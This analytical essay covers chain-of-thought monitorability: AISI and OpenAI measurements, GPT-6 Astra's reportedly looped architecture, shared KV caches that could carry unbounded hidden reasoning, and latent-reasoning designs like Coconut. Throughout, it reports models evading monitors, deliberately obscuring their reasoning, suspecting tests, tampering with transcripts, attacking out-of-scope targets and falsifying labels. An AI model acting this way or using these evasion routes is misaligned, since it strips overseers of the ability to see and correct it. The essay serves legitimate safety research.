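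A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can happen in activations. The results broadly fit this. Instead of running a large model at low effort, a company could run a smaller one at higher effort, which would be about as capable and easier to monitor.

The smaller model needs more computation in total because it has to write many more tokens. Suppose the large model has four times as many parameters and so needs about four times as much computation per token. If the large model answers in 1,000 tokens and the small one needs 8,000 to do equally well, the small model uses twice as much computation. These numbers are invented, and the real ratio depends on which models and effort levels a company compares. The company could instead use the doubled computation to let the large model write 2,000 tokens, which would probably produce slightly better answers.

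OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for two different amounts. In its summary of the results, the tax is the extra computation that the smaller model needs to match the larger one. In its detailed comparison, both options include the extra computation, and the tax is the capability lost by using it on the smaller model. OpenAI describes this loss as small and the gain in monitorability as much larger. It adds that companies may have to accept such a tax to use more capable models safely in high-stakes settings.

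This is good news for anyone who hopes companies will give something up for monitorability, but there are reasons for caution. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models was noticeably out of line with the rest. The capability tests were also similar to the training tasks, so the loss might be greater on unfamiliar work. And the comparison leaves out waiting time. In the example, the user would wait for 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000, and the small model probably wouldn't write eight times as fast.

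More fundamentally, the swap works only if the company would otherwise run the larger model at low effort. On the hardest tasks, the company would want the larger model to reason for as long as possible, and a smaller model may not match its performance at any effort level. These tasks could well include those where monitoring matters most.

The experiment also provides little evidence about which part of the architecture matters. The larger models had more layers but also longer vectors and more pretraining, and any of these could have made them harder to monitor.

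### Better pretraining means more unwritten reasoning

A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), tried to separate some of these influences. It measured two abilities that should make monitoring harder: no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing out any reasoning, and CoT controllability, which is how well a model can control what appears in its chain of thought. The study found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, but so does lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after pretraining.

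Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pretraining aims to reduce this uncertainty, so companies can hardly avoid doing so if they want better models. Wang and colleagues caution that neither of their measures is a perfect substitute for monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become less useful to monitors as models become more intelligent.

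draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought. The post calls on all leading AI companies to publish how the two are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

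If this is right, keeping the standard transformer won't preserve monitorability indefinitely, because each new generation of models can do more unwritten reasoning with the same architecture. That would weaken the case for accepting a large disadvantage to keep it. However, draganover argues that architectural changes can add to the effect of lower perplexity. A company that avoids those changes would still have more time to develop other ways of monitoring its models.

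It is hard to tell how much each factor contributes. The study of open models described earlier gives the most direct evidence on depth, but its models with more layers may also have been better at predicting text. A cleaner experiment would train models with different numbers of layers to the same perplexity and compare what they can do without writing out their reasoning.

### The UK government's measurements

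The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises what these tests have shown about monitorability. In May 2026, AISI warned that several foundations of AI oversight were likely to weaken. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that by December many of the properties AISI tracks were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

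One of those properties is no-CoT capability, which the researchers tested by giving models maths problems without letting them write out any working. They estimated each problem's difficulty by how long it would take a strong competition student. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes.

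This is nearly a sevenfold increase, which would take about twice as many layers if the relationship between layers and task length in those open models applied here. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before producing a token, so greater depth is a plausible explanation. But the two studies used different tasks and models, and the calculation ignores any improvement in Astra's pretraining.

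Forty minutes of a student's work also isn't the same as 40 minutes of planning an attack, because a maths problem states everything the solver needs, while an agent working against its overseers would have to find things out and react to them. Still, the margin was much wider at six minutes, and a company that relies on its model having to write down dangerous plans should want to know how quickly that margin is shrinking.

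AISI also tested monitors that are given only a model's actions. In a weakly protected simulated environment, recent models evaded such a monitor more often than earlier models had, although it still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. So companies can't rely on monitoring actions to compensate for a less informative chain of thought.

Oversight also includes finding out what happened after something goes wrong. AISI cites recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face that METR investigated. The agents in that attack tampered with their own transcripts, so investigators need a way to check that a written record is genuine before drawing conclusions from it.

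### Can models control what they write?

A model that can reason without writing could leave its plans out of the chain of thought if it can also control what it writes there. Researchers test this control by telling the model, for example, to avoid a certain topic in its reasoning or to end its reasoning with a particular phrase.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that several leading models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. It took the result as good news, because a model that can't follow such instructions may also be unable to disguise its reasoning from a monitor. In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, but the gains shrank as size increased. Control fell quickly when models reasoned for longer or had more post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning.

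However, a model may fail at this only because nobody has trained it to succeed. METR (2026) trained open reasoning models to follow one set of instructions about their reasoning, then tested them on a different set. In early results, the models became meaningfully better at following the second set. This suggests that models can learn a fairly general ability to control their reasoning, and might pick it up from training that has another purpose.

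Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase controllability. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's March result that more post-training was associated with less control. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. If so, a company can't assume that its next round of reinforcement learning will be harmless because the last one was.

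AISI's tests also show that recent models are getting better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, this is still difficult for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. That limit helps monitoring, because models are most likely to need their chain of thought on long tasks. AISI measured only what models do when explicitly told to leave things out, so its results don't show how often they do so in ordinary use.

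### Effects of training on the chain of thought

In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI had several reasons to worry that this kind of training would make models harder to monitor. Besides the effect of limits on length, a model might learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in a low reward, even if nobody grades the chain of thought. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI doesn't rule out that much longer training would have a different effect.

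Grading the chain of thought directly is riskier, because a model could learn to write reasoning that scores well and leave out the rest. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on its models' reasoning. OpenAI has nonetheless graded chains of thought by accident, as Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. The Redwood reviewer found the evidence fairly convincing and wrote that it removed about 80 percent of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

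Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage to make chains of thought more useful. It rewards a model when its reasoning has high mutual information with its output, so reading the reasoning should greatly reduce someone's uncertainty about what the model will do. For example, if a model has eight equally likely answers, identifying the one it will give takes three yes-or-no questions. If the chain of thought narrows the choice to two, one question is enough, so the text has provided two bits of information.

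This method doesn't use a monitor during training, so the model doesn't directly learn to fool one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative. One had learned to shorten its reasoning, another had learned to hide things from a monitor, and the third had trained on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged chains of thought, the training also made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses.

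The method still puts pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI tries to avoid. A model might also earn the reward by announcing what it will do without giving its real reasons. That would be enough for a monitor that only needs to block a harmful action, but less useful for finding out what the model is ultimately trying to achieve. Training had caused the damage in all three models, so the results don't show whether the method would work on a model that writes less because its architecture lets it do more of its reasoning internally.

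## GPT-6 Astra and its looped layers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to press reports, the model is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once for each token. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the loops made its reasoning harder to monitor. If they did, companies could protect monitorability by avoiding or limiting loops, but if the cause was the model's greater intelligence, giving up loops would reduce performance and do little for monitorability.

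### How looping works

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open looped transformer from July 2026, has 22 layers and runs all of them twice. A token's vector passes through layers 1 to 22, as in a standard transformer, then returns to layer 1 for a second pass. Each layer uses the same weights (its learned numbers) both times, but the second pass starts with a vector that already contains the results of the first. The model chooses the next token only after the second pass. By then the vector has gone through 44 layers, although the model stores weights for only 22.

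Suppose the agent looking for the double-charging bug runs on a model with 32 layers, and a result computed at layer 30 shows that the retry code sends the request again. Without looping, the model has two layers left to build on that result before it has to output a token. If it runs its layers twice, it has 34. Looping therefore allows more unwritten reasoning between tokens, but very long reasoning still has to go through the text.

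Looping appeals to companies because it gets more computation out of the same weights, so a model of a given quality takes less memory to store. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes speculation about Astra's design that draws on another study, in which running a block twice helped about as much as having 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like a standard one with 10 trillion. Looping doesn't save computation in itself, since running 22 layers twice takes about as much as running 44 different layers once. It doesn't shrink the KV cache either. The vectors differ on the second pass, so Nanbeige stores separate keys and values for each pass.

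Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that looped transformers have matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. A stricter comparison suggests a much smaller saving. *SMELT* (2026) ran the middle half of a model's layers twice but made its vectors narrower, so that each token took about as much computation as in a standard model, and added experts to bring the number of parameters back up. It estimates that the looped design reached the same prediction error with 6.8 to 18 percent less training compute. On a billion-dollar training run, a company that refused to loop would pay an alignment tax of roughly $70 to $180 million.

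The extra passes seem to help with reasoning but not with remembering facts. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) found that looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its results on multi-step maths problems. This matters for monitoring because a standard transformer has to write down its multi-step reasoning.

### Loop counts in research models

The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. Geiping and colleagues revived it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) with a model called Huginn, which has two layers at the start, a repeated block of four, and two at the end. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, and with 64 loops, 260. More loops helped with maths word problems and programming,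 but Huginn's score on a test of common-sense sentence completion largely levelled off after about eight.

Later models have used far fewer loops.

| Model | Parameters | Loops per token |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro (2025) | 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | 3 billion | 2 |
| Loopie (2026) | 20 billion, about 2 billion of them active | 2 |

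The number of loops alone is a poor guide to a model's depth. ByteDance's Ouro repeats a stack of 48 layers, so its four loops take each token through 192 layers, more than Huginn's 32 loops do.

Nanbeige's developers tried a third loop and found that it brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. Researchers had long found that, for the same amount of computation, multiplying a model's parameters improves it more than multiplying its loops. Loopie's developers say their two-loop model overcomes this. The post on Astra's architecture includes an AI-written summary of further papers, most of which the post's author hadn't read. According to the summary, ordinary looped models get worse between three and six loops and collapse at nine, while a stabilised version trained with up to 12. If the summary is accurate, only a small number of loops currently makes economic sense,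 at least in models up to Loopie's size. The post's author knew of no direct test of whether more loops would help a leading model.

### From the leak to the system card

At the start of September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth similar to Huginn's. It also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible, but many AI safety researchers were still alarmed. On 2 September, Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that such techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the step was "potentially reckless". Investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct the attack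 on Hugging Face, and Wildeford thought OpenAI should be making its models easier to monitor.

A few hours after the article appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded on X. Pachocki wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. (A computation graph, like the circuits described earlier, shows which calculations depend on which.) Pachocki added that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on architecture.

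This calmed many of the critics. Based on the statement, the same post guesses that Astra uses three or four loops and concludes that the model still has to write out its reasoning on complex tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, welcomed the information but pointed out that the number of loops might be adjustable and that OpenAI might have set it low only for now.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, partly does this by reporting the decline in monitorability prominently and in detail. But its section on data and training doesn't mention layers or loops, so outsiders can't work out how much the architecture contributed.

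### What the system card measured

Astra has far more control over its written reasoning than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, since longer ones are harder to control. In those between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI told the models not to think about the question. Astra filled its chain of thought with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

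It could do that because it didn't need written reasoning to answer the question. AISI, which tested Astra for the card, estimated that Astra could solve maths problems that take a strong student 30.9 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. The figure of about 40 minutes in the previous section comes from AISI's later report.

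| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning, OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning, AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Went beyond the authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible | 48% | 0% |
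| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI also ran its standard monitorability tests. Monitors that read only the chain of thought generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes nothing at all. When Astra reasoned at greater length, most of the gap closed, except on two tests. In those, OpenAI's change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. This failure is more worrying because getting the model to write more wouldn't fix it.

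Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it did, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra. When OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, especially against monitors that read only the chain of thought. However, it couldn't hide tasks that required long written reasoning.

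### Better behaviour, judged partly by the same text

The lower half of the table shows why OpenAI was willing to release Astra. To compare how the two models behave in ordinary work, OpenAI replayed its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools and had a monitor flag anything that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. Astra had 53 percent fewer flags. OpenAI's launch announcement reports the result on unauthorised targets, which comes from a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran the experiment on falsified labels.

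Some results point the other way. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation and left the simulated internet access on. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only two of 500 when they ruled it out. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra searched for credentials such as passwords more often than Sol did.

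A bigger problem is that Astra's chains of thought often include suspicions that it is being tested. Apollo found them in 41 percent of the chains at a high reasoning effort and 51 percent at the highest, so it doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that the model is safe. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks the suspicion was less common, at 9.6 percent for Astra and 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had voiced it, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

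But this check works only if Astra writes down its suspicions, and the same card shows that Astra writes down less than Sol. A company might reasonably prefer a better-behaved model that is harder to monitor, but some of the evidence that Astra behaves better depends on its chain of thought being informative.

### Why did monitorability fall?

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. It found that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models, and that control and capability without a chain of thought rise together. Korbak, who worked on the question at OpenAI, attributed the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

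*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) also attributes the longer trend to causes other than architecture, including better pretraining and models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning. Another cause it gives is that reasoning now mixes with messages to people, other AIs and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, which makes it harder to keep that supervision away from the private reasoning.

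Some of the decline fits this account. More capable models tend to write less for the same result. For instance, GPT-5.6 Luna needed about 80 percent more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to perform about as well.

Critics accept that capability explains part of the fall but argue that the fall was too large to be just a continuation of the trend. By one rough estimate, a model of Astra's general ability should have had a no-CoT result of five to nine minutes in AISI's maths test, but Astra's was 30.9 minutes. This gap is a good reason to look for another cause, but it doesn't show that the loops are that cause. Contaminated test problems, new training data or indirect pressure on the chain of thought could produce a similar gap.

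Pachocki's figure for depth doesn't rule out loops either, because it compares Astra with GPT-4, not Sol. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra were twice as deep as GPT-4, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Judging by the earlier study of open models, Astra would need only about 2.3 times Sol's depth to explain the whole increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. This probably overstates the effect of loops since, according to the post, repeated layers probably help less than new ones. But loops could plausibly account for a large part of the increase.

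OpenAI's denial also covers only control over the reasoning. The card's sentence about architecture doesn't mention no-CoT capability, which some architectural changes improve, as Wang and colleagues found. If the two abilities rise together because no-CoT capability helps with control, loops might have increased Astra's control indirectly.

The cleanest way to settle this would be to train a looped and an ordinary model to the same perplexity and compare how well each can be monitored. OpenAI could do this with models much smaller than Astra. If the looped model were no harder to monitor, greater intelligence would be the better explanation.

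Running Astra itself with fewer loops would be a cheaper test. If its no-CoT capability fell much more than its knowledge of facts, that would suggest the capability comes from the loops, because *Beyond Parameters* found that looping helps with reasoning but not with memorising. A model may do badly at a loop count it wasn't trained on, so OpenAI might first have to retrain Astra briefly.

Without running new experiments, OpenAI could publish the depth, perplexity and no-CoT results of Sol and Astra side by side. If Astra's no-CoT results are no better than expected from its perplexity, there is little reason to credit the loops with any extra ability to reason without writing.

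I think the existing evidence supports OpenAI's explanation for part of the decline but doesn't show what caused the rest. OpenAI holds nearly all the information that could settle the question.

### Raising the number of loops later

The main reply to the alarm about Astra is that a model's depth matters more than how the model achieves it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that 32 layers run twice are not inherently harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. The author guesses that the looped model would be slightly easier to monitor, because using the same weights twice restricts what it can compute.

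The looped model may be easier to deepen after training than the 64-layer model. To deepen the 64-layer model, a company would have to add layers and train them, and deeper models are slower and more expensive to train. With the looped model, the company might only have to change a setting. Huginn's developers rarely used 64 loops in training, yet the model could make good use of them afterwards. A company could do nearly all its training cheaply at two loops, then raise the number with a little extra training once a competitor pulls ahead. By the approximate formula given earlier, running all the layers of the 64-layer example four times would increase its depth from 5,696 to about 22,800, more than that of any open model that reasons in text.

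The setting matters more if extra loops keep improving performance. Results from the research models suggest that they often don't, and that a model may behave unpredictably at loop counts it wasn't trained for. The post's author is therefore less worried about models with hundreds of loops, but still thinks someone is much more likely to build a model 10,000 operations deep with loops than without them.

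Moderate increases in depth could matter too. The author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for a model to work out a robust way of faking its tool records without writing anything down, but thinks 10 or 20 times might be. Joey Yudelson, who commented on a draft of the post, estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on one benchmark. His estimate is for new layers, so a model that loops through the same layers might need an even larger increase.

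### A precedent for rivals

Several of the experts Kahn cites worried more about what other companies would do next than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard.

Pachocki's public statement was meant to prevent the same thing. If competitors wrongly believed that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, they might feel free to give up on it too. Huginn, Ouro, Nanbeige and Loopie had already made looping public before Astra came out, but a successful product is a stronger argument for a technique than a research paper. Companies also have a reason besides efficiency to prefer reasoning that nobody can read. As Kahn points out, it makes it harder to distil a model, that is, to train a cheaper model on its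 output.

OpenAI says in the system card that it won't accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gives no number for that limit, so rivals can't adopt the same one and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI stays within it.

### A shared cache could undo the limit per token

A small number of loops limits unwritten reasoning only if later loops can't pass their results to earlier loops at the next token. The KV cache determines whether they can. If each loop has its own place in the cache, loop 1 can look up only what loop 1 stored for earlier tokens, and loop 6 only what loop 6 stored. A chain of unwritten reasoning can then move to later tokens or later loops but never to earlier loops, so in a model with ten loops the chain can be at most ten loops long, however much the model writes.

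Separate places take up a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues also describe a version of Huginn in which loops share them. Suppose a model has ten loops but only five places. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on. When the model processes the next token, loop 1 looks in its usual place and finds the results of loop 6. The path looks like this:

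token 1, loop 1 → token 1, loop 6 → shared place → token 2, loop 1 → token 2, loop 6 → shared place → token 3, loop 1 → …

Each new token adds five loops to the chain, so after a thousand tokens it could be about 5,000 loops long. The chain doesn't have to pass through the written text. The model would still have to produce tokens to get more runs through the loops, but the tokens could be meaningless filler. Korbak and colleagues base their argument on written text being the only way for a result to get back to the lower layers, which would no longer be true. Geiping and colleagues note that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

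There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way. Nanbeige's developers found that sharing the cache between their two passes halved its size but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches. Pachocki's statement would also exclude such a path if the "computation graph" covers everything the model does while writing a reply. If it covers only a single token, the statement is compatible with a chain with no fixed limit.

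Long mental arithmetic can partly test for this path from outside the model. The model gets a problem with many steps, each of which depends on earlier ones, and may write only the final number. If it had this path and had learned to use it, it could update its running result at every step, however long the list. In one such test, with versions designed to rule out shortcuts, Astra managed roughly three times as many steps as the other models but still had a limit. This looks more like some extra depth than an endless path, although a model could also have the path without having learned to use it well.

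### What OpenAI has disclosed since

According to Kahn, Pachocki promised further details of Astra's architecture. OpenAI has since published a good deal about monitorability, including Pachocki's essay on 6 September and the study by Wang and colleagues on 10 November. It also revised the system card on 9 September, adding that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. On 17 November it released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

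Astra's loops are still known only from press reports. On 5 December, draganover still described GPT-6 Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer, citing The Information's article. If OpenAI published the depth, loop count and cache arrangement of both Astra models, outsiders could compare two closely related systems and see whether monitorability changes with the loops or with general ability.

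## Models that reason in vectors, and DiffusionGemma

A looped transformer performs a few extra rounds of computation before each token. Other designs let a model reason for many steps without putting its intermediate results into words. This can be useful because converting vectors into words takes computation and loses information, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). A company that rejects these designs may therefore give up speed or capability, and how much it gives up matters as much as how much reasoning the designs hide.

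### Coconut

The best-known design is Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) at Meta introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Two markers switch its vector reasoning on and off. Between them, the model feeds its top-layer vector directly back in as the next input instead of using it to pick a token. If the agent debugging the web shop reasoned this way, its conclusion that the retry loop sends the request twice would return to the first layer without being put into words. Each such "continuous thought" adds a whole forward pass to the opaque serial depth.

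The researchers started with ordinary written solutions. They replaced the first reasoning step with one or two vectors, trained the model, then replaced the second step, and so on until no written steps remained. They scored the model only on how well it predicted the text that followed the vectors. Without this gradual schedule, Coconut did slightly worse at grade-school maths than a model that learned to answer with no reasoning.

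All the experiments used GPT-2, a small and by now very old model.

| Method | Grade-school maths (GSM8k) | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same schedule, with identical "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| No reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Most of the gain on the logic puzzles must come from the training schedule, not from reasoning in vectors, because pause tokens (third row) did almost as well. Pause tokens are all the same, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer. In maths the vectors did help, though not enough to match written reasoning. Coconut's clearest advantage there was that it generated about eight tokens per problem instead of 25.

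### Full-bandwidth transformers

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written tokens and send a vector back alongside them. Their model has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens, so each token it picks carries at most about 17 bits of information. Its top-layer vector has 1,536 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold about 24,600 bits. The model combines the two like this:

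next input = (A × previous top-layer vector) ⊙ σ(B × vector of the chosen token)

A and B are learned tables of numbers, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The content comes from the previous vector, and the chosen word determines how much of each part gets through.

This complicates training. A company can normally train on every token of a text at once, because nothing flows from the top layer at one token to the bottom layer at the next. The researchers preserve most of this advantage by running the text through the model as usual, shifting all the top-layer vectors one position to the right, and running the whole text again with those vectors mixed in. Only the last quarter of training uses these extra passes. Training can still be unstable. One schedule worked for a model trained on 200 billion tokens but failed at 400 billion,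 so the researchers had to add more passes at the end.

The largest models have about a billion parameters. Once trained, they generate text only 2.3 percent more slowly than a standard transformer. The table gives scores after instruction tuning and expresses training computation as the number of tokens a standard model could process with the same amount of computation.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion | Full-bandwidth, 600 billion | Same, reading the prompt twice | Standard, 1,000 billion |
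|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 68.4 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 46.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

None of the standard models used exactly as much computation as the full-bandwidth model, but interpolating between them suggests that one trained with 600 billion tokens' worth would score about 69, 47, 47 and 41 on the four tests. On that estimate, feedback adds roughly two points in maths and almost nothing in programming, unless the model also reads the prompt twice. Feedback looks more useful for a company that is short of good text rather than chips. The full-bandwidth model was trained on 400 billion tokens, and it beat the standard model trained on the same number on all four tests. Wang, Cai and colleagues estimate that the overall benefit is equivalent to having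 about 1.5 times as much training data.

In a comment on Arike's *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025), the researcher nostalgebraist asked whether reasoning in vectors replaces written reasoning or adds to it. In this model, vector reasoning mostly adds to written reasoning. The untuned model often wrote less when it had no examples to follow, but this effect was weaker after instruction tuning. The researchers suspect that the tuning examples, which came from ordinary written reasoning, taught the model to go back to writing out its reasoning in full.

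The paper points out that the total serial depth of writing a text grows the same way with feedback as without it, because the model still runs all its layers once per token. But this doesn't help a monitor, since the computation no longer has to pass through the words. By the approximate formula given earlier, one forward pass of this model has a depth of 1,776, so the longest unreadable path after a thousand tokens would be about 1.8 million steps.

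However, another experiment in the paper suggests that the model makes little use of that path. The researchers rebuilt the KV cache from the finished text with a few parallel passes, each carrying feedback only one token further. Three passes reproduced the cache to within about 1.2 percent, and the predicted next token matched in 99.88 percent of positions. If the model had depended on long chains of unwritten results, three passes shouldn't have been enough. The test covered only four maths solutions, and training had used just a few passes. Reinforcement learning with the feedback switched on might teach a model to use much longer chains. Wang, Cai and colleagues warn that their design makes chains of thought harder to monitor, and suggest building tools that read the vectors.

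### Abstract chain of thought

A design from IBM saves far more text. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) adds 64 new tokens with no initial meaning to a model's vocabulary. The model writes a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens, then answers in ordinary language.

To give the tokens a use, the researchers show the model a problem, a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer. While the model learns to produce the answer, it can attend to the problem and the new tokens but not to the written solution, so anything useful in the solution has to pass through the new tokens' positions. The researchers then train the model to produce the tokens from the problem alone. After three rounds of this, they use reinforcement learning to reward strings that lead to good answers.

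The main experiments used models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These results are for the largest, Qwen3-8B, compared with the same model after similar training on written reasoning. The token counts include the answer.

| Test | Written reasoning | Tokens | Abstract tokens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
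| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

Answering MATH-500 questions with a twelfth of the tokens, while scoring about two points lower, would be commercially very attractive. But a company that refused the new tokens could still get part of that benefit. The paper also tested an older method that gradually removes written steps until the model does them in its layers. This reached 88.6 on MATH-500 with 169 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, which only abstract chain of thought received, the two methods scored within about a point of each other on the first three tests on this model. The older method also leaves nothing to read, but it adds no opaque serial depth, so the model can't use it for reasoning that doesn't fit into its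 layers.

The last row of the table shows another limit. At most 128 of the 3,438 tokens can be abstract, so the model must have written over 3,300 ordinary tokens per problem, presumably including much of its working. The researchers also switched off the Qwen models' "thinking mode" for these comparisons, so it is unclear how the method would compare with a model that reasons at full length.

Shuffling the abstract tokens lowered the MATH-500 score from 90.6 to 82.8, so their order matters and the strings seem to carry information. A few tokens are very common and many are rare, as with words in a human language. Ramji and colleagues hope this will help people study what the tokens mean, but so far it is only a pattern of frequencies.

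A token from a set of 64 carries at most six bits, much less than an ordinary word, so abstract chain of thought sends less information back to the first layer than written reasoning does. But nobody can read it, because the tokens' meanings came entirely from training on what was useful to the model, not from human text. Redwood Research therefore counts every abstract token as another unreadable step, like one of Coconut's vectors.

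### Decoding the vectors

Some vectors are fairly easy to decode. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies a model's own output layer to an internal vector to see which words it is closest to. When Hao and colleagues did this with Coconut's first thought in a maths problem, they often found intermediate values of the calculation. In a small model that reasons in six vectors, the third and fifth held the two intermediate results of a three-step problem. Researchers have also swapped vectors between problems and seen the model's behaviour change as expected, which suggests the model uses what they decoded.

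A vector can also reveal options that a written chain of thought would leave out. Hao and colleagues made Coconut switch to words after one or two vector thoughts and measured the probability it gave each possible next step. In one puzzle, the most likely step after the first thought had a probability of 0.33, and several alternatives were still possible. After the second thought, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to a step that followed from one of those alternatives. A model that writes its reasoning would usually have chosen one path by then.

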